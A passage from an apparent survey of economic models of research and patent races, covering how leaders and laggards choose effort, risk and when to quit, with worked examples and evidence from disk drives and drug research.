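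Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, lets firms vary their effort and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. A firm's chance of success depends on both its current effort and its accumulated knowledge, which remains useful even if the firm spends nothing for a while. The first small amount of effort costs very little, so a laggard has no reason to stop completely. A leader with a large stock of knowledge already expects to win, so it gains less by hurrying and tends to ease off. Eventually the laggard works harder than the leader, although it may work less early in the race if each addition to knowledge is more productive than the last.

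Doraszelski developed this model because earlier ones didn't fit some well-known races. In 1998 Celera Genomics challenged the Human Genome Project, which had a long head start in sequencing the human genome. The Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster in 1999, while Celera completed a draft in 2000. Doraszelski also cites four empirical studies, published between 1973 and 1997, in which at least some firms tried to catch up. This evidence rules out preemption as a general law, but it doesn't support Doraszelski's explanation over leapfrogging. Celera, for example, was using a faster sequencing strategy, so it had reason to think it could pass the Project.

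Firms may also disagree about whether a project is promising. In Moscarini and Squintani's model, neither firm is ahead, but each has private information about how soon a discovery is likely. While its rival stays in, a firm infers that the rival may know something encouraging, so it stays longer than it otherwise would. When one firm quits, the other learns how pessimistic its rival was and may quit immediately, wishing it had done so sooner. A firm whose information is much more discouraging than its rival's still quits early, even though it might have stayed if it had known what its rival knew.

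### Learning from the leader

When the leader makes a breakthrough, the laggard learns that it has fallen behind, but it may also learn that the problem is easier than it feared. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, sums up the second reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?"

Dosis and Muthoo (2019), in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition*, work out which reaction wins. Two firms again need to complete two stages, but they don't know whether the project is feasible at all. Each failure makes both more pessimistic, while a single success by either firm proves to both that the project can work. Firms can stop and return whenever they like. Let c be the cost of working at full capacity for one period, and p the chance that this completes a stage if the project is feasible. After the leader has completed the first stage, the laggard stays only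 if the prize is worth more than

2c/[p(2 − p)] + 2c/[p(1 − p)].

If c is 1 and p is one in ten, this is about 33. With a prize of 30, the laggard leaves as soon as the leader completes the first stage, even though the laggard now knows that the project is feasible and could return later. Preemption can therefore occur even when exit is reversible.

With a prize of 35, the laggard stays in the race, and it may even work harder than before it fell behind. Suppose repeated failures have reduced both firms' confidence in the project to 54 percent. In equilibrium, each then works at about 60 percent of capacity, holding back partly because it hopes to learn from the other's success. If one succeeds, the other stops doubting the project and works at full capacity. When the prize is just large enough to keep the laggard in, competition from it reduces the leader's expected payoff from about 23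 to 17.

A leader therefore has reason to announce a breakthrough at once if the news will drive the laggard out, and to hide it if the news will encourage the laggard. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* models a related problem in AI development, where a laboratory that publishes a safety warning may speed up a rival by revealing its own progress.

Dosis and Muthoo's example is superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. In 1986 Bednorz and Müller reported it in a ceramic at 35 kelvin, a higher temperature than had seemed possible. After another group reported it at around 90 kelvin the next year, hundreds of scientists rushed into the field. The case supports the claim that a success can attract competitors, but it may be an unusually favorable example, because anyone could learn from the publications which kind of material to try. Dosis and Muthoo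 similarly assume in their model that if one firm's approach can work, so can the other's. A laggard pursuing a different method would learn less from the leader's success.

### When the race may already be over

Experiments can take years to produce results, so a competitor may have to invest without knowing whether a rival's earlier work has succeeded. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a long line of investors who each decide once how much to put into a project that may be impossible. Every result arrives after the same delay, and the first success to arrive wins the whole prize. Nobody is known to be ahead, but later investors may already be behind.

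If results arrive without delay, everyone invests fully until repeated failures make the project look too unpromising, and then stops for good. A delay can produce pauses instead. In one example, the delay is one unit of time, say a year, and investors initially put the chance that the project is feasible at 40 percent. Everyone invests fully for slightly less than half a year. Then nobody invests because, with so many results pending, the risk that an earlier investor will succeed first makes a new investment unprofitable. After a year the first results arrive. If they are failures, investors become more pessimistic about the project but less afraid that somebody has already won, and investment resumes at about 40 percent of its original level. If investors had initially put the chance of feasibility above about 58 percent, investment would have declined without a pause.

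Klein and colleagues illustrate the choice with the search for planets around other stars. Michel Mayor began building a new instrument for the search in 1990, after several teams had been looking since the 1970s without success. By the time Didier Queloz joined Mayor as a doctoral student in 1992, these failures had made the project look less promising but had also discouraged many competitors. In 1995 they found the first planet known to orbit a Sun-like star, and they shared in the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics for the discovery.

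## A race won over several stages

A tennis player who loses the first set can still win the match, and a research team that reaches one milestone late may reach the next one first. Luck affects each stage, so a slight lead need not end the race at once, whereas in the simplest patent race it can. The contestant who is behind must decide how hard to compete for the next stage, knowing that winning it may only draw them level.

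In the main model of Harris and Vickers, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Only the distance between the two sides matters in this model, but the same results hold, under certain conditions, when each side has its own distance to the finish. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage patent race. The firm that completes the first stage spends more on research than its rival, and both spend more if the rival catches up. A follower in such races tends to fall further behind because it works less than the leader.

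### Why the leader works harder

Part of the explanation is that a firm would speed up as it neared the end even if it had no competitors. A firm with one stage left is working for the whole prize, while a firm with two stages left is working for the right to attempt the last one, which is worth less. Doraszelski calls this the pure progress effect.

Rasmusen's unpublished paper *A Theory of Rivalry* (1989), on whether number two tries harder, gives an explanation that does depend on the rival. Two players compete over several periods, and in each period a player is ahead, level or behind. Both work hardest when they are level, because each can then either take the lead or lose ground. A follower who draws level therefore improves its position but has to work harder in the next period. A leader who stays ahead keeps its position and avoids that extra effort, so it has more to gain from working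 now than the follower does. In the last period there is no later effort to avoid, and the leader and follower work equally hard.

### A race solved from the end

Konrad describes a race that shows how large this difference can be. Two players, A and B, compete for a prize worth 1, and Konrad calls each stage a battle. At position (1,2), A needs one more win and B needs two. A player's stake in each battle is the difference between the value of its position after winning and after losing.

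Suppose each battle is an all-pay auction. At (1,1), the next battle decides the race. Neither player expects to profit from an even all-pay auction, so the position is worth nothing to either of them. At (1,2), A gets 1 if it wins and moves to (1,1) if it loses, so its stake in the battle is 1. B's stake is zero, because losing ends the race and winning only takes it to (1,1). B therefore spends nothing, and A wins the race unopposed.

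With lottery battles, each player spends 1/4 at (1,1) and wins half the time, so the position is worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 to each player. At (1,2), A's stake is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 and B's is 1/4 − 0 = 1/4. By the earlier formula for two sides that value a prize differently, v₁²v₂/(v₁ + v₂)², B spends (1/4)² × 3/4 = 3/64, or about 0.047. A spends three times as much, 9/64, and wins the battle three quarters of the time.

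To solve (1,3), we first need the value of (1,2) to each player. At (1,2), B has a one-in-four chance of reaching a position worth 1/4 and exerts effort of 3/64, so (1,2) is worth 1/16 − 3/64 = 1/64 to B. A has a three-in-four chance of getting 1, otherwise reaches a position worth 1/4, and exerts effort of 9/64, so (1,2) is worth 3/4 + 1/16 − 9/64 = 43/64 to A. A's stake at (1,3) is therefore 1 − 43/64 = 21/64, while B's is 1/64. The formula gives an effort of about 0.014 for A and 0.0007 for B.

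The same steps give the efforts at positions further from the finish.

| Position | A's stake | B's stake | A's effort | B's effort | B's chance of winning the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| (1,2) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.047 | 12.5% |
| (1,3) | 0.33 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.0007 | 0.6% |
| (2,2) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 50% |
| (2,3) | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.027 | 10% |
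| (3,3) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 50% |

B never stops trying completely, but its effort at (1,3) is about a seventieth of its effort at (1,2). A also tries less hard, exerting a tenth as much effort at (1,3) as at (1,2), because it would still be ahead after a loss.

Most of this comes from the effort the players would have to spend if they drew level. The prospect of that effort discourages the laggard from catching up and gives the leader a reason to prevent it. If the players could settle the race at (1,1) by tossing a coin, that position would be worth 1/2 to each, so at (1,2) they would have equal stakes of 1/2 and make equal efforts. In a lottery battle at (1,1), each player instead spends effort worth 1/4, which lowers B's stake at (1,2) to 1/4 and raises A's to 3/4. In an all-pay battle, each spends 1/2 on average, which lowers B's stake to zero and raises A's to 1.

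This is also why B spends less at (2,3) than at (1,2), although it is one win behind in both and has more time to recover at (2,3). If B drew level at (2,2), it would still have to spend on at least two more battles.

### Why the first battle is fierce

Winning an early battle is very valuable because it discourages the loser. In the all-pay race, the player who wins at (2,2) then takes the prize unopposed, so both players spend as much on the first battle as they would if it were the only one.

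The effect is weaker with lottery battles but still large. A men's final at Wimbledon starts at (3,3). If the players were equally likely to win every later set, winning the first set rather than losing it would raise a player's chance of winning the match from 31 percent to 69 percent. In Konrad's race with lottery battles, it raises that chance from about 10 percent to about 90 percent. Each player's stake in the first set is 0.70, slightly more than at (2,2), even though the finish is further away. Konrad cites Klumpp and Polborn, who find similar discouragement in US presidential primaries, which are also held in sequence.

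Both sides can therefore compete hard at the start of a race and then put in much less effort, even though neither has run out of money or lost interest in the prize.

### The tug-of-war

In a tug-of-war, unlike in the races above, a loss cancels an earlier win, and a player takes the prize only by winning a certain number more battles than its rival. Harris and Vickers's main model has this form. Konrad and Kovenock (2005), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, solved a version with all-pay battles and players who discount the future, meaning that they value a prize less the longer they wait for it.

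Suppose two equal players start level, and each needs to get three wins ahead. Both fight hard in the first battle. The loser then gives up, and the winner takes the next two battles unopposed. The loser gives up because, even if it drew level, the next battle would be as fierce as the first, and the effort would offset everything it could expect to gain.

If the players are unequal, they fight in at most two neighboring positions, which Konrad and Kovenock call tipping states. In every other position, one player has given up. If there are two tipping states, each player has the advantage in one of them. If the player with the advantage wins the battle, the rival gives up. If that player loses, the contest moves to the other tipping state, where the rival has the advantage.

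Tipping states can be far from the middle, because a player's strength can make up for being further from winning. Suppose A needs to gain four wins on B, B needs only two on A, and A values the prize 5 percent more than B does. If waiting for one more battle makes the prize worth 10 percent less, this position is a tipping state in which B has the advantage. A stays out of the next battle about 79 percent of the time and wins it about 11 percent of the time. If waiting makes the prize worth only 1 percent less, however, B gives up immediately, even though it is ahead. When players are patient, the number of battles left matters little and a small difference in strength matters a lot. A lower cost of effort has the same effect as valuing the prize more.

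Few real competitors give up after one loss. *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* (Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan, 2020) solves a tug-of-war in which each battle is a lottery, with a player's chance of winning equal to their share of the total effort. The laggard always makes some effort and sometimes regains the lead. The leader works harder, by a margin that grows with the gap, and total effort falls as either player gets closer to victory. The formulas imply that a leader exerts about 1.6 times as much effort as the laggard when one win ahead, 2.5 times as much when two ahead, and 4 times as much when three ahead. The laggard's chance of winning the next battle falls from 39 percent to 29 and then to 20. These effort ratios are the same however many wins victory requires.

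Like Doraszelski, Karagözoğlu and colleagues also assume that the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing, which gives the laggard another reason not to stop completely. Discouragement in their model is gradual, much as in a single lottery contest with a large head start.

### Knowledge that works without further effort

A leader in Konrad's race must win another battle before its earlier wins are worth anything. But in Doraszelski's model, accumulated knowledge can produce the discovery without further spending, so a leader with a lot of it spends less. He calls this the pure knowledge effect, and it works against the pure progress effect.

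Doraszelski solved the model numerically under 1,458 combinations of assumptions. In half of them, each addition to a firm's knowledge improved its chances by the same amount. After Doraszelski excluded a few of these cases because of numerical problems, the laggard always outspent the leader. In the other half, each addition helped more than the one before, and the laggard outspent the leader at every stage in only 13 percent of these cases. In many of the rest, the laggard outspent the leader only after building up enough knowledge of its own.

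In one example, the leader begins with a large stock of knowledge and the laggard with none. The laggard outspends the leader throughout and narrows the gap, partly because old knowledge gradually loses its value, but it still wins only about 28 percent of the time.

A laggard can be discouraged even while outspending the leader. In one version of the model, where current research helps a firm only by adding to its knowledge, the laggard always reduces its spending as the leader's knowledge grows. It still spends more than the leader, because the leader has reduced its own spending even further. Researchers who compared only the two firms' budgets would miss this discouragement.

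Whether Doraszelski's model suits a particular race depends on whether past work can pay off without further spending. His example is bacterial cultures, which keep growing after researchers start them and may produce a result later. Knowing how to design a machine doesn't pay off in this way if somebody still has to build it. Doraszelski acknowledges that if knowledge helped only firms that kept spending, the leader would have more reason to work, and the results would be closer to those of the multistage races.

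### Prizes for single battles

A laggard may keep fighting because each battle is worth something in itself. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) adds a prize for every battle to the all-pay race. The prize might be the money for winning one tournament in a season-long championship or, in research, a technique that reduces the firm's costs elsewhere. Grossman and Shapiro considered having the government create such prizes by issuing patents for intermediate results.

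Suppose the race is worth 100 to each player and each battle is worth 10. When the players are level, each spends 55 on average. If one player falls a win behind, it fights only for the 10, because drawing level is worth nothing to it. The leader fights for 110, because a loss would return it to the level battle, which is worth nothing to it either. The player who is behind spends less than half a unit on average and wins the battle about 5 percent of the time.

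If the laggard falls another win behind, its effort rises to 5 and it wins the next battle half the time. Like the laggard, the leader now fights only for the 10, because it would still be ahead after a loss. The laggard's effort is therefore lowest when it is just behind, where the leader fights hardest to stay ahead.

Konrad and Kovenock conclude that a player far behind has a considerable chance of catching up, but this depends on the size of the battle prizes. Small prizes keep the laggard active but give it little chance of winning the race. At (1,3) in the example, the laggard wins only about 1 percent of the time, and this would rise to only about 6 percent if each battle were worth as much as the race itself.

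### A last stand

Gelder (2014), in *From Custer to Thermopylae*, studies a race in which the loser also suffers a penalty and players discount the future. The laggard makes a last stand to avoid the penalty, and the leader defends its lead if the laggard threatens it.

Without discounting, a penalty would not have this effect in an all-pay race. It would increase the difference between winning and losing, as a larger prize would, and a larger prize does not help a laggard for whom drawing level is worth no more than losing. With discounting, winning a battle at least postpones the penalty.

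Suppose the winner gets 100, the loser pays 1,000, and anything that arrives one battle later counts for 10 percent less. At (1,3), winning is worth 90 to B because it delays the penalty by one battle. Winning is also worth 90 to A. That is the discounted value of the prize, and losing would leave A at (1,2), a position worth nothing to it because it would have to fight hard there to avoid a level battle. Each player therefore spends 45 on average, and B is as likely to win the battle as A. Without the penalty, B would give up. With a larger penalty, B would fight harder than A.

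The last stand rarely succeeds in this example. B's chance of winning the whole race from (1,3) is about 1 percent. Even if B wins the next stage and moves to (1,2), A's stake is ten times as large as B's. Catching up is easier under other assumptions, and Gelder finds that close races are common when the penalty is large compared with the prize.

In a tug-of-war, a heavy penalty for losing can prevent the contest from ending. Konrad describes a case, drawn from work by McAfee, in which the loser loses more than the winner gains. A player close to defeat would then resist so strongly that its rival would gain nothing by continuing to push. Both may prefer to stay near the middle and make no effort. Karagözoğlu and colleagues report that Agastya and McAfee (2006) found that such a contest also has an opposite equilibrium, in which effort tends to rise as either player approaches victory. The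 theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur.

### Disk drives and drug research

Economists have struggled to test these models on real research because they need to know both what each firm is doing and how far behind it is. The gap is unusually easy to measure in disk drives. Manufacturers competed to store more data in a given space, so economists can compare the density of each firm's drives with the best available. Lerner (1997) found that firms trailing the leader were more likely to innovate than the leader. According to Doraszelski, Khanna (1995) found something similar in high-end computers, where firms that fell behind the technological frontier tried to catch up.

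These results are evidence against the view that laggards generally give up, but the two industries were not much like a race for a single prize. A firm could sell an improved drive even if that drive was not the best on the market, so most improvements had some value of their own. The laggard may also have had more to gain, because a better drive from the leader would partly replace the leader's existing sales, while one from a laggard could take customers from everyone else. Laggards also disappeared from the disk-drive industry more slowly than one would expect in a winner-take-all race.

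Lerner's finding also concerns innovation, which is not the same as effort. A trailing firm can study its rival's products and may find the next improvement easier to make than the leader does, so it could innovate more often while spending less.

*Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) examined spending directly. Ten large drug companies supplied confidential records covering more than 17 years of individual research programs, such as the search for a certain class of blood-pressure drugs. Cockburn gives further details in *Risk and Return* (1999), published by Britain's Office of Health Economics. Five of the companies were American and five European, and together they did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The study measured success by patents, counting only those filed in at least two of the three main jurisdictions (the United States, Europe and Japan).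 It covered the discovery of drugs but not their later development and testing.

Companies might increase spending at the same time because they are racing, or because a scientific discovery has made the whole field more promising. To separate the two, Cockburn and Henderson tracked the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year as discoveries that might have prompted companies to invest. Once they allowed for such shared influences, they found little or no relationship between a company's spending and that of its rivals, and changes in spending were also unrelated. The best predictor of a company's spending on a program was what it had spent the year before.

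Cockburn and Henderson also found that companies tended to do better when their rivals did well. If a company's competitors produced 10 percent more patents per dollar than average, the company produced about 2 percent more. Cockburn and Henderson attribute this to spillovers, in which companies learn from each other's discoveries. In such a field, a leader's breakthrough may make the laggard's next step easier, even though it takes away one patent the laggard could have won.

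The weak relationship between rival drug companies' spending is good evidence that they didn't routinely match each other. It is much weaker evidence about discouragement, because the study didn't compare companies that were ahead with those that were behind. If companies close to the leader spent more when the leader did, and those far behind spent less, the two responses could cancel out. Cockburn suggests that the relationship might be weak because some companies gave up, as a runner might if he had to start 20 metres behind an equally good rival.

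Other features of the industry make widespread quitting less likely. Cockburn reports that companies seldom opened or closed programs, and that funding was fairly steady over three to five years. A company that fell behind could also aim for other prizes. Squibb patented captopril, the first successful drug of the blood-pressure class, in 1977, and at least 12 oral drugs in the class existed by the time of Cockburn's account. Patients respond differently to similar drugs, so a company that had lost the race for the first patent could still find a market for its own drug, though some critics regard the later drugs as wasteful copies.

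## A contest in which competitors choose how much risk to take

Research teams choose their methods as well as their budgets, but most of the races described so far leave out the choice of method. Whether a team that is behind tries a riskier method or quits depends largely on how much it would save by quitting.

### When stopping saves nothing

Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, model two players who can change how erratic the race between them is, but not its average course. Each receives a continuous payoff that rises with its position, up to a limit. Patient players play it safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. The limits on the payoffs help explain this, because a player near the top has little to gain from a longer lead and a lot to lose from a shorter one, while the reverse is true for a player near the bottom. Under a further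 condition, both players take risks while they are close, and one soon becomes dominant.

In *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance*, Cabral (2003) gives conditions under which the same pattern occurs in a race between firms that choose a safe or a risky technology. He connects it with the view in sport that a trailing side has nothing to lose.

A laggard can also gamble by choosing a different method from the leader's, even if that method is no riskier. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral 2000), two firms each have a fixed research budget and choose one of two paths in every period. If both choose the same path, they succeed or fail together, so the gap stays the same. If they choose different paths, their results are independent.

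Suppose two laboratories are looking for a better superconductor, and each can test one of two materials a year. The first material works half the time and the second 40 percent of the time. If the leader tests the first material, the laggard can't gain on it by testing the same one. If the laggard tests the second, it has a 20 percent chance of gaining a step on the leader and a 30 percent chance of losing one. It should therefore choose the worse material if gaining a step would help it more than one and a half times as much as losing a step would hurt it.

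The leader wants to copy the laggard, and the laggard wants to be different, so in equilibrium both randomize. If the benefit of gaining a step is twice the harm of losing one, the leader tests the better material 80 percent of the time and the laggard only 20 percent. The gap then grows by an average of 0.06 steps a year, although both laboratories spend the same amount. Trying to be different can therefore put a laggard further behind even if it is not discouraged.

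Cabral compares this with a sailing race between two boats, where the leader covers the laggard by staying on the same course. With more boats, the leader can't cover them all, and Cabral suspects that research races with more than two firms are also more complicated. The result also requires the paths to be almost equally promising, because if one is much better, both firms take it.

Players can't save money by quitting in either Cabral's race or Cabral and Anderson's model. Firms in Cabral's race spend a fixed budget whatever happens, and players in Cabral and Anderson's model can't leave. A laggard therefore keeps competing however large the gap, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of recovery is better than none. A team is in much the same position if its funding is guaranteed for the next five years and can't be moved to other work.

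### How risk changes effort

Most laggards can at least reduce their effort, and the amount of risk affects how much effort is worth making. In *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, Kräkel and Sliwka (2001) study both choices in a ranking contest like the one described earlier, where the higher total of ability, effort and luck wins. The difference in ability can also represent a lead. The two sides first choose how much luck affects their scores. Each then sees the other's choice and decides how hard to work.

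Let Δ be the gap between the two sides, and let σ be the standard deviation of the difference in their luck. If luck is normally distributed, one more unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by about φ(Δ/σ)/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. This quantity measures the chance of a close finish, where effort can change the result. Kräkel and Sliwka assume that the cost of effort grows with the square of effort, so both sides exert effort in proportion to this quantity.

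| Gap | Return to effort with a spread of 1 | Return to effort with a spread of 2 | Laggard's chance of winning with a spread of 1 | Laggard's chance of winning with a spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.193 | 31% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.121 | 2% | 16% |

At a gap of 2, doubling the spread more than doubles both sides' effort, because it makes a close finish more likely. At a gap of 0.5, doubling the spread reduces effort, because the finish is likely to be close anyway and more luck makes effort less decisive. Doubling the spread starts to raise effort at a gap of about 1.4. For any given gap, effort is highest when the spread equals the gap.

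A gamble therefore reduces discouragement when the gap is large. Suppose the prize is 100, an effort of e costs 12.5e², and the gap is 2. With a spread of 1, the laggard spends about 0.6 on effort and has an expected profit of about 1.7. With a spread of 2, it spends about 2.9 on effort, but its expected profit rises to 13 because it wins much more often. The leader also has to work harder and wins less often, so it prefers the smaller spread.

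When the gap is small, the leader may also want to gamble. At a gap of 0.5, raising the spread from 1 to 2 lowers the leader's expected winnings by about 9 but saves it 17 in effort. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, found that equal competitors who choose both risk and effort take too much risk and make little effort. Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the competitor with the most moderate result, which would work better for an employer than for a research race.

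Kräkel and Sliwka also find an exception. If the prize is large enough compared with the cost of effort, a laggard that is far behind may choose less risk so that the two sides don't push each other into working hard. This exception looks fragile. In the example with a gap of 2, the cost of effort would have to fall by a factor of nearly six before the laggard was indifferent between the two spreads. At that point, the laggard's effort under the formula would cost 17 and win it 16 on average with the larger spread, and cost 3.4 and win it 2.3 with the smaller. The laggard would do better to make no effort, so these efforts are no longer an equilibrium.

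*Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players* (Kräkel, 2007) models a contest in which neither side has a lead, but one side, the underdog, gains less from winning and so has less reason to work. If the underdog can choose any amount of risk, it does best to choose as much as possible. With unlimited risk, luck alone decides the winner, so both sides stop making an effort and the underdog wins half the time. When the choice of risk is more limited, the underdog may prefer less of it, because more risk can raise the favorite's effort by more than the underdog's. Kräkel and co-authors later tested choices of risk and investment in the laboratory.

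These predictions assume that each side knows whether it is ahead. In *Less Risk, More Effort*, Jacober and Santos-Pinto consider two equal competitors who each overestimate their own ability. If the error is large enough, both think they are comfortably ahead and take less risk to protect that lead. Luck then matters less to the outcome and effort matters more, so both may work harder than competitors who judged themselves correctly. By the same logic, a competitor who was behind but believed they were well ahead would have no reason to gamble.

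### Choosing both effort and method

Firms in a patent race can also choose both how much to invest and how much risk to take. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* models a race with two stages. The leader invests more than the laggard, but the laggard is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that require the same effort on average. A laggard can therefore be discouraged from investing and still take more risk.

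In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews (2016) gives a different reason for changing methods. Two firms try repeatedly to produce the best version of a product, and a single success puts the laggard in front. With the standard method, research costs the laggard more the further behind it falls, because it must acquire the leader's knowledge and skills before improving on them. The other method, which Andrews calls "crazy," is less likely to succeed for the same effort, but it doesn't depend on the leader's knowledge, so it costs the same at any gap.

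If only the standard method exists, the laggard puts in less effort as the gap grows and eventually puts in none. If both methods are available, it uses the standard method up to a certain gap and the crazy method beyond that. After the switch, its effort no longer changes with the gap, so a larger lead doesn't discourage it further. However, the laggard would still do nothing if the crazy method were not worth any effort.

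In one of Andrews's simulations, the laggard switches away from the standard method when it is two steps behind. At that point it works harder than it would with only the standard method, but it succeeds less often because each unit of effort achieves less. When it is three or more steps behind, it succeeds more often than it would with only the standard method. The leader responds by working less, partly because a longer lead no longer discourages its rival.

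The crazy method also affects firms that aren't using it. If it becomes slightly cheaper, a firm loses less by falling far behind and gains less by getting far ahead, so both firms make less effort while they are close. They also spend less time using the crazy method, even though it is cheaper, because large gaps take longer to develop and a laggard that has switched to it catches up sooner.

Andrews uses this model to explain why Bednorz and Müller tested ceramics for superconductivity in the 1980s, when most researchers expected organic compounds to do better. Neither was an expert in organic compounds, and catching up became harder as others learned more about these compounds. Histories of the field rarely mention the other laboratories that doubtless fell behind in the same way, tried something unusual and found nothing.

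### Safe work, a gamble, then quitting

An invented example shows how the three responses are related. The prize is 100, and staying in the contest costs 5. The leader's result is fixed, and the laggard wins if it does better. With its usual method, the laggard's results follow a normal distribution with a spread of 1, and the gap is how far their average falls below the leader's result. The laggard can instead choose a gamble with a spread of 2 and an average result 1 lower.

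A competitor who trails by Δ wins with the usual method if luck adds more than Δ, which is Δ standard deviations. The gamble's average result is worse by 1, so luck must add more than Δ + 1, but its standard deviation is 2, so this is only (Δ + 1)/2 standard deviations. The two methods give the same chance of winning at a gap of 1, and the gamble gives the better chance at any larger gap.

| Gap | Chance of winning with the usual method | Chance of winning with the gamble | Best choice | Expected payoff of the better method |
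|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 22.7% | Usual method | 25.9 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | Either method | 10.9 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 10.6% | Gamble | 5.6 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | Gamble | 1.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 4.0% | Quit | −1.0 |

The laggard needs at least a 5 percent chance of winning to recover its costs. If it could use only the usual method, it would quit at a gap of 1.645. If it can also gamble, it uses the usual method up to a gap of 1, gambles from 1 to 2.29, and quits beyond that.

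If staying cost nothing, the laggard would gamble at every gap above 1, as in the models without an exit. If staying cost more than about 16, it would quit before the gap reached 1 and never gamble. An observer who sees a laggard gamble could therefore conclude that staying costs it fairly little compared with the prize.

Now suppose the gamble also halves the cost of staying, as it might if the laggard saved money by skipping safety work. The laggard then needs only a 2.5 percent chance of winning to justify staying, so it stays up to a gap of about 2.92. It also starts to gamble a little sooner, at a gap of about 0.82. If it could halve its costs without changing its results, it would use the usual method up to a gap of 1 and the gamble from there up to 2.92. With no gamble available, halving the costs would move the quitting point only from 1.645 to 1.96.

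In this example, corner-cutting is most attractive to a laggard that is too far behind to win by careful work but not far enough behind to quit. The laggard will cut corners over a wider range of gaps if doing so takes less effort or has more variable results, but it still quits once the gap is large enough.

In *Creativity Under Fire*, Gross (2018) found a similar order of responses in commercial logo design contests. As competition increased, designers moved from adjusting their earlier work to trying original ideas, and when it became heavy they stopped submitting designs. In the model Gross outlined for VoxEU, designers compete for a winner-take-all prize and choose between a safe "tweak" and a risky "experiment." A designer can face many good rivals without being far behind any of them, but heavy competition and a large gap both reduce the chance that a safe entry will win.

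### A laggard that can gamble more than once

The invented example has only one round, and its leader never reacts. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, drops both restrictions. Two players pay a steady cost to stay in a race, and a player who leaves can't return. Each player can progress at a constant speed or choose a risky move that makes progress erratic. At any moment, whoever is ahead may succeed and win the whole prize.

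The laggard always takes the risky move while it stays in the race, however poor the move's average result, and quits once the gap reaches a certain size. If both players made steady progress, the gap would never change and the laggard would be spending resources on a race it was certain to lose. In the single-round example, the laggard works safely at first because it can win by ordinary luck, whereas in Liu's race safe work leaves the order unchanged.

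Suppose the prize is 100, staying in costs 10 a year, and the leader succeeds after five years on average. The risky move yields the same average progress as steady work, but its results over one year have a spread equal to a year of steady progress. Ignoring interest, Liu's equations imply that the laggard quits when it is about 1.3 years behind.

| Change to the example | Gap at which the laggard quits |
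|---|---|
| None | 1.3 years |
| The risky move makes only half as much progress on average | 1.15 years |
| The risky move has half the spread | 0.7 years |
| Staying in costs half as much | 2.3 years |

The point at which the laggard quits depends much more on the spread of the gamble's results than on their average. Halving the average progress moves that point by about two months, while halving the spread moves it by almost eight, because the laggard relies on unusually good results. If the spread shrinks to nothing, the slightest lead ends the race, as in the simplest patent race.

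In this example, not even the leader can recover its costs if success usually takes ten years or more. Faster success makes staying in the race more profitable, but if the leader is likely to succeed within months, the laggard has no time for its gambles to work.

The leader's response depends on how much progress the risky move makes on average. If it makes no more than steady work, the leader avoids it. If it makes slightly more, the leader works steadily while the race is close and takes the risky move when the laggard is about to quit, because a good result would drive the laggard out and a bad one would still leave a long lead. Both players may then be taking risks just before the race ends. If the risky move makes much more progress than steady work, both players use it throughout.

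### What moves the quitting point

In the single-round example, the laggard should stay if its chance of winning is at least

(cost of staying + outside option − second prize)/(first prize − second prize),

where the second prize goes only to a laggard that stays to the end. With a cost of 5, a first prize of 100 and nothing else, this is the 5 percent used above. The next table changes one thing at a time, and the gamble is always available.

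| Change to the example | Chance of winning needed to stay | Gap at which the laggard quits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2.29 |
| Staying costs 10, or leaving is worth 5 | 10% | 1.56 |
| The laggard has already spent 4 of the 5 | 1% | 3.65 |
| A second prize of 4 for a laggard that stays | 1% | 3.62 |
| A second prize of 20, even for a laggard that quits | 6.25% | 2.07 |

An outside option has the same effect as a higher cost. Two teams with the same gap and budget may therefore respond differently if one could easily move its staff to other profitable work and the other would have to dismiss them.

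Past spending is irrelevant to the decision to quit, so a laggard that has already paid for most of the work will gamble at gaps where it would have quit earlier. Desperate gambles are therefore more likely late in a project, when quitting would save little.

As in the patent races above, a second prize keeps a laggard in longer only if the laggard must stay in to receive it. In Liu's example, the laggard quits when it is 1.3 years behind if there is no second prize, and about 1.9 years behind if the second prize is 25. With a second prize of 50, it never quits, because its share of the expected gains covers its costs. If a laggard receives the second prize even after quitting, the prize only reduces the difference between winning and losing, so the laggard quits sooner.

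Liu also asks how an organizer with a fixed budget should divide it to get a success as soon as possible. If the budget is large enough to keep both players in the contest permanently, the organizer should split it almost equally, with slightly more for the winner. Otherwise, the organizer should give everything to the winner.

Whether the laggard gambles can depend on who pays for accidents. Suppose the gamble in the single-round example has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that costs 50. If the laggard has to pay, the gamble costs it another 5 on average. It then never gambles, because gambling raises its chance of winning by less than 5 percentage points at any gap, and it quits at a gap of 1.645. If the accident harms only outsiders, the laggard gambles up to a gap of 2.29, as before. Making the laggard liable therefore stops it from gambling and makes it quit at a smaller gap.

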